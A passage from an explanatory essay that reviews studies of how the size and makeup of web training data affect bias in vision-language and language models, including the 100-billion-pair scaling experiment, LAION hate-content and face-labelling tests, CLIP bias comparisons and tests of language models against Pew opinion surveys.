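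A page written entirely by a model adds tokens without adding a person to the sample. But a restaurant owner who uses a chatbot to polish a menu is still publishing something new about local food. The estimate of 24% counts both fully generated and edited pages, so it doesn't show how much of the growth adds no new people to the sample.

### What developers disclose

Researchers can study these problems in Common Crawl because anyone can download it. They know much less about the largest AI companies' own crawls. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, and that outsiders don't know how the crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first. Copyright lawsuits give the companies a reason not to disclose this.

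California's Training Data Transparency Act, one of two laws that now require some disclosure, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they include private, copyrighted or AI-generated material. A federal court denied a challenge from xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, AI-generated data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr notes that readers cannot use such statements to evaluate how a dataset might affect particular populations.

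The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks most developers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Such a list could cover most of a dataset, since the most central 10% of domains supplied about 62% of Common Crawl's text pages between 2019 and 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues. The list would show whether a developer relied heavily on a particular newspaper or forum, but not who wrote there or what the developer took from the other 90% of domains.

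To measure selection bias, researchers need a census, a random survey or some other source that does not depend on the crawl. Even a complete copy of the data would not be enough by itself, just as the council's answers were not enough in the tram survey.

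## Experiments that change only the amount of data

As Common Crawl grows, its mix of sites and its share of machine-written pages also change, so comparing models trained on an early crawl and a later one can't isolate the effect of volume. A cleaner method is to draw random fractions of one huge collection and train the same model on each. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, did this at Google DeepMind with up to 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as in the largest dataset previously reported. They measured representation bias, association bias and performance disparity, and found that the three responded differently to more data.

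### One collection at three sizes

The team gathered images from public web pages, with each page's title and the short description attached to each image. It removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. It also created two smaller datasets by randomly sampling 10% of the collection (10 billion image-text pairs) and 1% (1 billion pairs).

Random fractions this large have almost exactly the same composition as the whole. For example, about 0.036% of the pages in each of the three datasets are in Telugu, a language of southern India. That is roughly 360,000 pairs in the smallest dataset, 3.6 million in the next and 36 million in the full collection. Similarly, the tram council left its questionnaire up for longer and kept hearing from the same sort of people.

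Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models of three sizes on each dataset, the largest with about 600 million parameters. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, counting repeats. This meant using each pair once with the full collection, ten times with 10 billion pairs, and a hundred times with 1 billion. Models of the same size therefore used the same amount of computing, so those with more data did not also get more training.

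But a hundred passes over the same data may be too many. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising a thousand kinds of object, the accuracy of the largest model trained on 1 billion pairs fell from 71.0% to 70.4% in the last two-thirds of its training. Comparing 10 billion pairs with 100 billion is therefore the better test of what new examples add.

The design tests volume without new sources, which could make the results better or worse.

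### The preference for "male"

The team measured representation bias by recording whether each model matched random ImageNet photographs more closely with the label "male" or "female". A model with no overall preference would choose each label about half the time.

| Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 83.2% male | 84.5% male | 85.2% male |
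| Middle | 88.2% male | 86.4% male | 85.5% male |
| Largest | 86.8% male | 85.0% male | 86.6% male |

Training on a hundred times as much data made the smallest model slightly more likely to choose "male" and the middle one slightly less likely, and did not change the largest. Increasing model size did not reduce the bias either.

This is what the theory predicts. A photograph of a goldfish contains no information about whether to choose "male" or "female", so the model has to fall back on general patterns in its training data, like the language model asked for a comment from an undescribed townsperson. Every random fraction of the collection has the same patterns. (The 85% is not an estimate of men's share of the data. The test counts which label scores higher, however narrowly, so a modest imbalance in the captions could produce a very lopsided result.)

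To measure association bias, Wang and colleagues gave the models photographs of men's and women's faces and pairs of job or status labels, such as "nurse" and "doctor", "secretary" and "manager", or "housekeeper" and "homeowner". They compared how often the models assigned each label to men and to women. The links between gender and occupation did not weaken as the data grew. The paper presents these results in charts without a significance test, so they are better evidence against a large improvement than against a small one.

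### Rare languages

Adding data helped much more with rare languages. The test used 3,600 photographs that people had captioned in 36 languages. Given a photograph, the model had to pick out its caption from all the captions in one language. In Telugu, the largest model was right 3.6% of the time after training on 1 billion pairs, 26.9% after 10 billion and 34.7% after 100 billion.

Telugu's share of the data was constant, so the improvement must have come from the number of examples. Telugu is recognizable from the caption itself, so the model doesn't need to estimate how common the language is, only to have been trained on enough examples of it.

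Repeating the same examples partly substituted for adding new ones. With 10 billion pairs, the largest model reached 16.2% in Telugu after one pass and 26.9% after ten. With 1 billion pairs, only about 360,000 of them in Telugu, it never got above 5%, however many passes it made.

The team also averaged the results separately for seven rare languages and for the more common ones. From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, the largest model gained 2.8 percentage points in the rare languages and 1.3 in the others. Over the full hundredfold increase in data, its gap between the two averages shrank from 33 points to 29. The smallest model's gap was just under 28 points both before and after the increase, because the common languages gained as much as the rare ones.

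Even 100 billion pairs were too few for Māori. It accounts for about 0.001% of the pages, or roughly a million pairs in the full collection, and the largest model found the right Māori caption about 1% of the time. At a constant share, giving Māori as many examples as Telugu had would take a collection of about 3.6 trillion pairs. (Increasing the rare languages' share directly is a much cheaper option, and Wang and colleagues tried that as well.)

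### Where a photograph was taken

Wang and colleagues also found that going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on standard benchmarks, which they describe as Western-centric (p = 0.9), but did on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002). A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the extra data had no effect.

The second figure probably overstates the certainty because the results are not independent. The six cultural tests use only three collections of photographs, and every test reuses the same few models. The direction is still fairly consistent, since 16 of the 18 cultural results across the three model sizes improved.

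The best-known result uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world. Given ten labelled photographs from each place, the middle-sized model correctly identified where other photographs came from 35.9% of the time when trained on 10 billion pairs and 41.7% when trained on 100 billion.

Results from earlier in training make it doubtful that data volume caused all of this gain. A model trained on the 10-billion-pair dataset need not repeat any pairs until it has seen 10 billion examples. Until then, models trained on the two datasets have seen equal numbers of distinct pairs from the same mix, so they should score about the same. The table shows how many percentage points the models trained on 100 billion pairs lead those trained on 10 billion by, averaged over the three model sizes.

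| Test | After 3 billion examples | After 10 billion | After 33 billion | After 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| English captions (COCO) | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Telugu captions | −0.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Dollar Street locations | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

On Telugu, the lead follows the pattern expected if more data caused it. It is close to zero while both models have seen the same number of distinct examples, and grows once one model starts repeating examples. On Dollar Street, most of the lead is already there before any examples repeat. The choice of subset is unlikely to explain this, since a random 10 billion pairs should closely match the whole dataset. Some other difference between the training runs may be responsible. For the middle-sized model, the lead grew from 1.6 points to 5.8 after the datasets diverged, so the amount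 of data may well have helped, but for the other two sizes the lead hardly changed.

The extra data improved the model's ability to tell where a photograph comes from more than its ability to recognise what is in it. Scores rose by an average of 3.6 points on the cultural tests of location, but by 0.5 on those that involve naming an object or a landmark.

Wang and colleagues found only a weak relation between a model's starting accuracy and its gain across tests of varying difficulty. This weakens the objection that models improve less on Western benchmarks because they already do well on them and have less room to improve. The team also built their middle-sized models into PaliGemma, which answers questions about images and writes captions for them. The larger datasets brought no consistent improvement there, even on the multilingual tasks.

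### Gaps between incomes and regions

Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling to 100 billion pairs reduces performance disparity, but their figures only partly support this. They measured disparity as the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups, using income groups for Dollar Street and six world regions for GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

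| Test | Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, by income | Smallest | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| | Middle | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| | Largest | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| GeoDE, by region | Smallest | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| | Middle | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| | Largest | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The regional gaps are smaller with 100 billion pairs than with either of the other datasets. For the two larger models, the gaps narrowed because accuracy improved. The largest model's accuracy on African photographs rose from 91.5% with 1 billion pairs to 93.6% with 100 billion, while its accuracy on European ones rose by about one percentage point. The smallest model's gap narrowed because its accuracy fell in all six regions, and fell slightly more in Europe than in Africa.

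The income gap is about ten times as large, and for the two larger models it barely changed. The middle-sized model recognised 33.7% of the objects from the poorest homes with both 1 billion and 100 billion pairs. For the richest homes, it recognised 63.4% with 1 billion pairs and 64.1% with 100 billion. Each income group has about 5,000 photographs, so chance could shift a gap by around a point. Only the smallest model's improvement of 3.5 points is clearly larger than that, and most of it came from the first tenfold increase in data.

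Under the scaling law from Rolf and colleagues, an income gap that remains after a hundredfold increase in data looks more like a difference between the groups' floors than a shortage of examples. The labels may be part of the cause. To score the models, Wang and colleagues matched Dollar Street's topics to ImageNet categories, and a category based mostly on one kind of stove may fit another kind badly. Objects from the poorest homes may also be so rare online that even 100 billion pairs contain too few of them, as with Māori. The two explanations require different remedies, but the totals for each income group aren't enough to distinguish between them.

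### Accuracy rises with the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured scarcity more directly. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests, mostly objects such as a goldfish or a hat, plus some activities and scenes. In five training datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs, they counted the pairs in which both the image and the caption contained each concept. They then compared these counts with how well 34 models recognised, retrieved or drew the concepts.

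Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(examples of the concept).

Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of points, *b*. If *b* is 8, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds 8 points, and the next 8 points require another 90,000 examples.

Now suppose that one kind of kitchen makes up a share *s*₁ of a dataset and a rarer kind makes up *s*₂. If the dataset has *N* pairs and both kinds follow the same line, then

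gap = *b* × log₁₀(*s*₁*N*) − *b* × log₁₀(*s*₂*N*) = *b* × log₁₀(*s*₁/*s*₂).

If the common kitchen appears 100 times as often as the rare one, the gap between them is 16 points whether the dataset has a million pairs or a billion. More data improves the models' recognition of both kitchens equally.

This is more pessimistic than the formula from Rolf and colleagues, in which part of the gap shrinks with every tenfold increase in data. Neither curve can hold at every dataset size. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the logarithmic line must eventually flatten, and rare concepts can then catch up. The Telugu results don't follow a straight line either, since the first tenfold increase added 23 points for the largest model and the second added 8.

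Another reason for caution is that Udandarao and colleagues mainly compared different concepts within the same dataset, instead of following one concept as its count rose. Rare concepts might also be harder to identify, as a wormsnake probably is compared with a dog. The trend remained when the team removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images from a dataset of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. It also remained in models trained entirely on artificial images and captions, with a different mix of concepts. These checks make it less likely that the trend is a by-product of overlap with the tests or of the web's particular mix of concepts, but they do not rule out differences in difficulty.

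More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets, and the same concepts tended to be rare in all of them. The correlation in concept frequency between any two datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the largest had more than 100 times as many examples as the smallest and their makers had chosen the images differently. A developer who moves to a bigger web dataset will probably find many of the same things scarce.

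To measure how this scarcity affects accuracy, the team built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 models tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap seemed to narrow for models with more capacity, so it may partly depend on model scale. None of this work measured accuracy for groups of people. Applying it to them assumes that a model learns what a rare group's homes or clothes look like in the same way it learns what rare snakes look like.

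### Smaller experiments, and text

More data from the same source can also make a model worse for a small group. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained simple models on the records of intensive-care patients from 12 American hospitals. As a control for their main experiments, which added data from other hospitals, they doubled each hospital's own training set from 1,000 patients to 2,000. This generally improved accuracy overall and for separate ethnic groups. At one hospital, however, accuracy rose overall and for white patients but sometimes fell for Black patients and those recorded as "other". The test sets had only 400 patients, so the figures for small groups are noisy, and some of these losses could be due to chance.

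There is less evidence for language models. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words, in which terms for men were twice as common as terms for women. They measured bias by how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype. The model's bias developed early and then levelled off, while its command of language kept improving.

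Adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped, which enlarged the text by about 59%, clearly reduced the bias. Duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sentences reduced it only slightly. This is useful evidence that the larger amount of text did not cause the improvement. However, duplicates contain no new information, so this is a weaker test than adding new sentences from the same sources.

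Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, found a bias that grew later in training. They tested versions of Pythia-6.9b, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved at different stages of its training. Each question gave the model a sentence about two people with different occupations and asked whether one of them was male, female or of unspecified gender. After about 80,000 training steps, the model began to do better when the right answer was "male" than when it was "female". The team's measure of this gap rose from 0.05 at that point to 0.73 at the end of training.

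Comparing a model with a later version of itself can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of more training, because the later version has had both. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by showing every model the same number of examples during training. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment for text, which would train language models on random fractions of one very large collection, use the same amount of computing for each, and then measure their social bias.

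## Comparisons of published image-and-text models

Most researchers can't afford to train the same model on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, as Wang and colleagues did, so they usually compare models that others have already trained and published. OpenCLIP, a public collection, offers nearly 200 of them, many based on CLIP, a design for vision-language models that OpenAI introduced in 2021. Comparing published models costs little and covers far more datasets than any one laboratory could try.

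Published models differ in several ways at once. A team with ten times as much data often also builds a larger model, trains it for longer and uses a newer training method. Researchers can compare models with the same architecture (the design of the network), but the larger dataset usually also contains different pages, chosen by a different filter. A comparison can therefore show that one dataset produced a more biased model than another without showing that its size was the reason.

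### Hateful captions in two LAION datasets

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, compared two collections of captioned images drawn from Common Crawl. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs, and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, has 2.32 billion.

They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. A program called Pysentimiento gave each caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it targeted particular people, and that it was aggressive. A caption counted if any of the three was above 0.5, so

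hate content rate = 100 × (captions with any score above 0.5) / (captions sampled).

The rate was 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The paper's figure for the increase is nearly 12%, which is cautious because it compares the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval with the bottom of the larger one's. The estimates themselves differ by about 15%, and with samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

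Size alone can't explain the difference either. A random fifth of LAION-2B-en would have almost the same rate as the whole, so the two datasets must differ in how their makers selected the pairs. Birhane and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. LAION's makers kept only pairs whose image and caption were similar enough according to an existing CLIP model, and they lowered the threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. They may also have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. The result doesn't establish a "scaling law", since it rests on two datasets and a changed filter. It is still a useful warning about how datasets grow, because developers who want a bigger dataset may often have to relax their standards in this way.

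The measure also depends on the program used to detect hateful text. In *Into the LAION's Den*, a later paper on the same captions, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) say they knew of no research on how well Pysentimiento handles different varieties of English or particular topics, and they ask others to repeat the test with different detectors. They print one caption that Pysentimiento gave a 90% probability of being hateful, a headline saying that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Many people would call it hostile, but it is also an ordinary kind of political headline.

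False alarms matter a lot when hateful captions are this rare. If the program wrongly flagged 0.2% of captions in both datasets, the true rates would be about 0.10% and 0.14%, and hateful captions would have become nearly 50% more common, not 15%. But if the larger dataset contained more headlines about immigration that the program wrongly flagged, false alarms could account for the entire rise.

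### Labels for photographs of faces

In the same 2023 paper, Birhane and colleagues tested what models had learned from the two datasets, using 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database. Everyone photographed wore the same grey T-shirt, kept a neutral expression and chose their own race and gender category. For each face, the model had to pick one of eight captions: a photo of a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. They took seven of these labels from OpenAI's own test of CLIP and added "human being".

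They compared three versions of ViT-L/14, a model with 428 million parameters, trained on different datasets.

| Training data | All faces labelled "human being" | Black women labelled "criminal" | Black men labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 21.2% | 14.0% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 41.3% | 77.4% |

The version trained on LAION-2B-en scored slightly higher at recognising objects in ImageNet, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought it an improvement.

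The follow-up paper, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), added smaller models, which gave the opposite result. In the larger ViT-L models, going from 400 million to 2 billion pairs made the label "criminal" 65% more likely for Black men and 69% more likely for Latino men. In the smaller ViT-B models, the label became 20% less likely for Black men and 47% less likely for Latino men. These figures seem to be percentage points, since the rise from 14.0% to 77.4% in the earlier paper is 63 points. The smaller models also became more likely to choose "human being".

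*Scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* (2024), the Mozilla Foundation's press release about the study, has a headline that mentions only the increase. It states that a larger training dataset makes a model more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but the study found this for only one of the two model sizes.

The evidence for the larger size is also weaker than a count of 14 models implies, because some are the same model saved at two points in training and only one is a ViT-L model trained on LAION-2B-en. Judging by its name, that model was trained on about 32 billion examples, counting repeats, whereas 32 passes over LAION-400M come to about 13 billion. The effect of more data therefore cannot be separated from the effect of more training.

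Changing the architecture made as much difference as changing the dataset. Among models trained on LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 labelled 14% of Black men as criminals, while the smaller ViT-B/32 did so for nearly all of them. A comparison of two datasets could therefore easily have come out differently with another architecture.

The scoring helps to explain the instability. The model gives each face and caption a similarity between −1 and 1. The test multiplies this by 100 and converts the results into probabilities, so that

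odds of one label over another = e^(100 × difference in similarity).

A difference of 0.01 makes one label 2.7 times as likely as another, and a difference of 0.03 makes it 20 times as likely. The percentages in the table depend only on which label scores highest, however small its lead. People also rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", and a plain head-and-shoulders photograph looks a little like a mugshot. The forced choice may therefore partly measure which caption suits the style of photograph.

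That can't explain the differences between races, because all the photographs have the same style. The larger model labeled 77% of Black faces, 71% of Latino faces, 61% of white faces and 28% of Asian faces "criminal". These figures are probably for men only, since the 77% matches the earlier result for Black men. Every model was more likely to give the label to Black and Latino people than to white and Asian people. The test is good evidence that the models had learned a racist association, but much weaker evidence about whether more data strengthens it.

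Birhane and colleagues concede much of this. They write that different labels, a different sentence or a different architecture could easily reverse the results, and that batch size and the number of training passes probably mattered too. They respond that they used the standard code and the most obvious choices, and still found it hard to avoid the harmful result. This is a fair point about the risk of using such models without modification, but it does not establish a general effect of dataset size.

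These results are dated. The two datasets are from 2021 and 2022, and newer models in OpenCLIP were trained on up to 12.8 billion pairs, often with different filters.

### Evidence that the mix of data matters

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) also studied these two datasets in *Size ≠ Fairness*. They found that going from 400 million to 2 billion pairs doubled the gender bias of OpenCLIP models. When they compared models of the same size trained on the same number of pairs, OpenAI's data led to more gender bias and LAION's to more racial bias. A developer choosing between the two sources would have to accept more of one bias or the other, and comparing the number of pairs would not show which source to choose.

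In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such biases in the data. They used image classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in the dataset's pictures. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. The team then counted how often each gender appeared with particular categories of caption words. A linear fit to these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models.

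The labels are imperfect, particularly for race, where the classifier matched human labels only about as often as people matched each other's. A good prediction also doesn't prove that the captions caused the bias. But the result fits the theory of association bias, since more pictures from the same sources would leave these proportions unchanged.

More data may even help a model to copy human prejudice. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied how CLIP models judge people's character from their faces. Models trained on larger datasets tended to show a pattern of judgements closer to the human one. A model that learns its data more accurately also learns the subtler biases in it.

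### What predicts association bias in 131 models

A comparison of only two datasets can't separate the effect of size from the effect of source. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets of 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs. It measured how closely each model linked different groups with pleasant or unpleasant things.

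For each name or face, they took its average similarity to pleasant words or pictures and subtracted its average similarity to unpleasant ones. They then compared two groups, such as young and old people:

*d* = (average for the first group − average for the second) / standard deviation across both groups.

A *d* of 0 means the model links both groups equally with pleasant things. A positive *d* means it favours the same group as the documented human stereotype.

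The team used a regression to estimate how this score varied with dataset family, architecture, number of parameters and number of training pairs. Only the dataset family made a significant difference. Models trained on LAION and DFN data scored 0.33 and 0.61 higher, respectively, than models trained on CC12M. CC12M is a small collection whose makers had removed many names, while DFN's makers had used a neural network to choose pairs that would make models more accurate.

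Ghate and colleagues conclude that a larger dataset does not in itself reduce or increase bias. They note that this contradicts Berg and colleagues, who found in 2022, across only nine models, that models trained on larger datasets tended to show less gender bias.

The finding about size is less conclusive than one might expect from the number of models. The regression also includes the dataset's family, so its estimate of the effect of size comes mostly from comparisons within families, and most families come in only a few sizes. A moderate effect could have gone undetected.

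The overall score also combines 26 tests, some of which compare flowers with insects, or musical instruments with weapons, rather than social groups. These tests produced the largest scores, and more accurate models tended to score higher on them, which is not really a fault. For race, the relation between accuracy and bias was significant and positive only when the test used pictures alone. For gender, it was negative in two of the four versions. The documented stereotype links women with pleasantness, so in those two versions the more accurate models were relatively more favourable to men. Part of DFN's high score may reflect people's preference for flowers over insects.

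### Misleading cues in 194 models

The largest comparison gives more support to collecting more data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 OpenCLIP models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Data scale was more consistently associated with better results than model scale, which is the scaling the title refers to.

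They use "bias" to mean relying on a misleading cue, such as identifying a cow by the grass around it. They used two tests. In CelebA, the model has to classify celebrities as blond or not, and the misleading cue is gender, because most of the blond people in the pictures are women. In UrbanCars, it has to tell city cars from country cars in artificial pictures, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead, as when a pickup truck, which counts as a country car, appears on a city street beside a traffic light.

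The score for each test is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on whichever group it gets wrong most often. In CelebA, that is usually blond men. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of scale and this score, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of training examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
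| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Average change with a larger model, all else equal | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The last row comes from 11 groups of models that differed only in size. Larger models were better at recognising ImageNet objects in 25 of 26 comparisons, but on average they did slightly worse with blond men, and the decline was larger with misleading backgrounds. The UrbanCars results were erratic. In one group, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as model size increased. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), another test of CLIP models, likewise found that large models still relied heavily on backgrounds.

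The correlation of 0.05 also depends on the wording of the captions. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with a standard set of 80 sentence templates, the correlation rose to 0.19. Data scale was still the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.49.

More training data also helped with the most difficult pictures, in which both the background and the object suggested the wrong answer. For these, the correlation between accuracy and the number of training examples was 0.54, about the same as when both suggested the right answer. The correlation between accuracy and model size fell from 0.52 when both suggested the right answer to 0.16 when both suggested the wrong one. Larger models seem to use context better, which helps only when the context is reliable.

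### How much of this is due to the amount of data

The datasets differ in source and filtering as well as size, so comparing the 194 models is not a controlled test of size. The CommonPool datasets come in four sizes, all of which Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered. Of the study's results, the averages for these four datasets come closest to showing what happens as one collection grows.

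| CommonPool examples | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

On UrbanCars, the average stops rising between 1 billion and 12.8 billion examples. On CelebA, most of the improvement comes in that last step. Both tests have only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would score about 50% in every group. The models trained on 13 million examples recognise almost nothing, and some of the gains at the start of the table are just models learning to see. The size of the models varied too, so the table can't isolate the effect of the data. (Ghate and colleagues also count some versions of CommonPool as filtered, which makes the averages harder to interpret.)

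The study also allows a comparison of the two LAION datasets with the architecture held constant. For the base-sized CLIP model that divides pictures into 16-pixel squares, going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised worst-group accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 67.2% on UrbanCars. For the version with 32-pixel squares, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 80.3% on CelebA but rose from 52.0% to 66.0% on UrbanCars. The move to LAION-2B, which made the label "criminal" more common in one model, improved three of the four results on this different kind of bias.

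Two other studies give more weight to the source of the data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examined why CLIP models stay accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. It ruled out the size of the training set and concluded that the main reason was its contents. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend, while models trained on OpenAI's data followed a different one. The LAION models handled unusual shapes better than the OpenAI models did, but handled unusual backgrounds and poses worse.

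Sarridis and colleagues also attribute a gap of about 25 points on UrbanCars to curation alone. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7%, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%.

Some filtered datasets seem to give better results, but the study doesn't show that filtering in general adds anything like 25 points. On CelebA, the same two datasets averaged 78.0% and 77.7%. The UrbanCars averages also cover different models. Base-sized CLIP models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scored around 70%, while three larger ones scored between 27% and 56% and pulled the average down. DataComp-1B, another filtered dataset, averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, the same as CommonPool-1B.

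This is consistent with the finding from Ghate and colleagues that DFN data goes with stronger associations, because a model can become better at recognising blond men while still linking some groups with unpleasant things.

### A billion random Instagram pictures

An older paper, *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022), reports the most favourable result for large uncurated datasets. The team trained models called SEER at Meta on a billion random public Instagram pictures from outside the European Union, without captions. They compared these with models trained on ImageNet, which has a little over a million pictures.

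In one test, the model received a person's face and had to find the most similar face in a collection of about 24,000. The answer counted as correct if the two people had the same gender.

| Training | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 67.5% | 91.8% | 24 |
| ImageNet, without labels | 62.1% | 93.0% | 31 |
| Instagram, without labels | 86.7% | 96.1% | 9 |
| Instagram, without labels, larger model | 93.9% | 95.8% | 2 |

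The models in the second and third rows share an architecture and training method, so the change of data probably accounts for most of the fall in the gap from 31 points to 9. Increasing the model to 10 billion parameters then removed most of the remaining gap, although a larger model did not help on UrbanCars.

The other results are less clear. The model trained on ImageNet with labels classified 6.0% of lighter-skinned women as animals or other non-human things, compared with 0.6% for the Instagram model of the same size. But the model trained on ImageNet without labels did so for only 0.2%, so the improvement came from the training method, not the Instagram pictures.

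On Dollar Street, the collection of household photographs, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 59.5% for the poorest homes and from 77.9% to 86.0% for the richest, narrowing the gap from 29.6 points to 26.5. Goyal and colleagues emphasise that the relative gain was 23% for the poorest homes and only 10% for the richest. But the error rate fell more for the richest homes, by 37% compared with 22% for the poorest. The test did not include a model trained on ImageNet without labels for comparison, so the training method may have contributed here too.

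The uncurated Instagram pictures are being compared with ImageNet, whose pictures are organised around objects and come mostly from Western countries, so this result need not contradict the case for filtering. The Instagram pictures came from 192 countries and included many more people. The team chose them at random, so they were a fair sample of a much wider sampling frame, though one still limited to public Instagram posts.

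Goyal and colleagues credit the diversity of the pictures. But they changed the source and the volume together, and they did not train a model on only a million Instagram pictures, which would have shown how much the other 999 million added. The 100-billion-pair experiment varied only the volume, and the income gap on Dollar Street barely changed for the two larger models.

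## Language models tested against population surveys and for stereotypes

The evidence about language models is less direct because there is no equivalent of the 100-billion-pair experiment for text. Some researchers give models the questions from an opinion survey and compare the answers with the public's. Others give them short texts designed to elicit a stereotype and count how often the models produce it. The models they compare seldom differ only in how much text they were trained on, and usually differ in size, age or training method.

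### Asking a model a pollster's questions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew Research Center had asked Americans on subjects from guns to privacy. For each question, they took the probabilities that a model gave to "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token, scaled them to add up to 100%, and treated the result as the model's distribution of opinion. They compared this distribution with the answers of all Pew's respondents and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

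Their measure of distance allows for the order of the answers, so that confusing "strongly in favour" with "in favour" costs less than confusing it with "strongly against". The Wasserstein distance is the least movement, counted in steps, that turns one distribution into the other. With *N* possible answers it can be at most *N* − 1, so

alignment = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1), averaged over all the questions.

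Suppose the tram council offers four answers, from "strongly in favour" to "strongly against", and a quarter of the town picks each. A model's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. To match the town, 15% of the answers must move from the first option to the second, 20% from the second to the third, and 15% from the third to the fourth. These moves add up to a distance of 0.5 steps, so the alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

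A model with no information about the town can score as high. If the town's answers were instead 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, a model that gave every option 25% would score 0.87. An alignment score therefore means little without the score for equal percentages to compare it with.

### Which Americans the models resembled

None of the nine models matched the American public closely. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

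Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI had trained some of its models further on human feedback, a process in which people judge a model's answers and software adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. These models were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well off.

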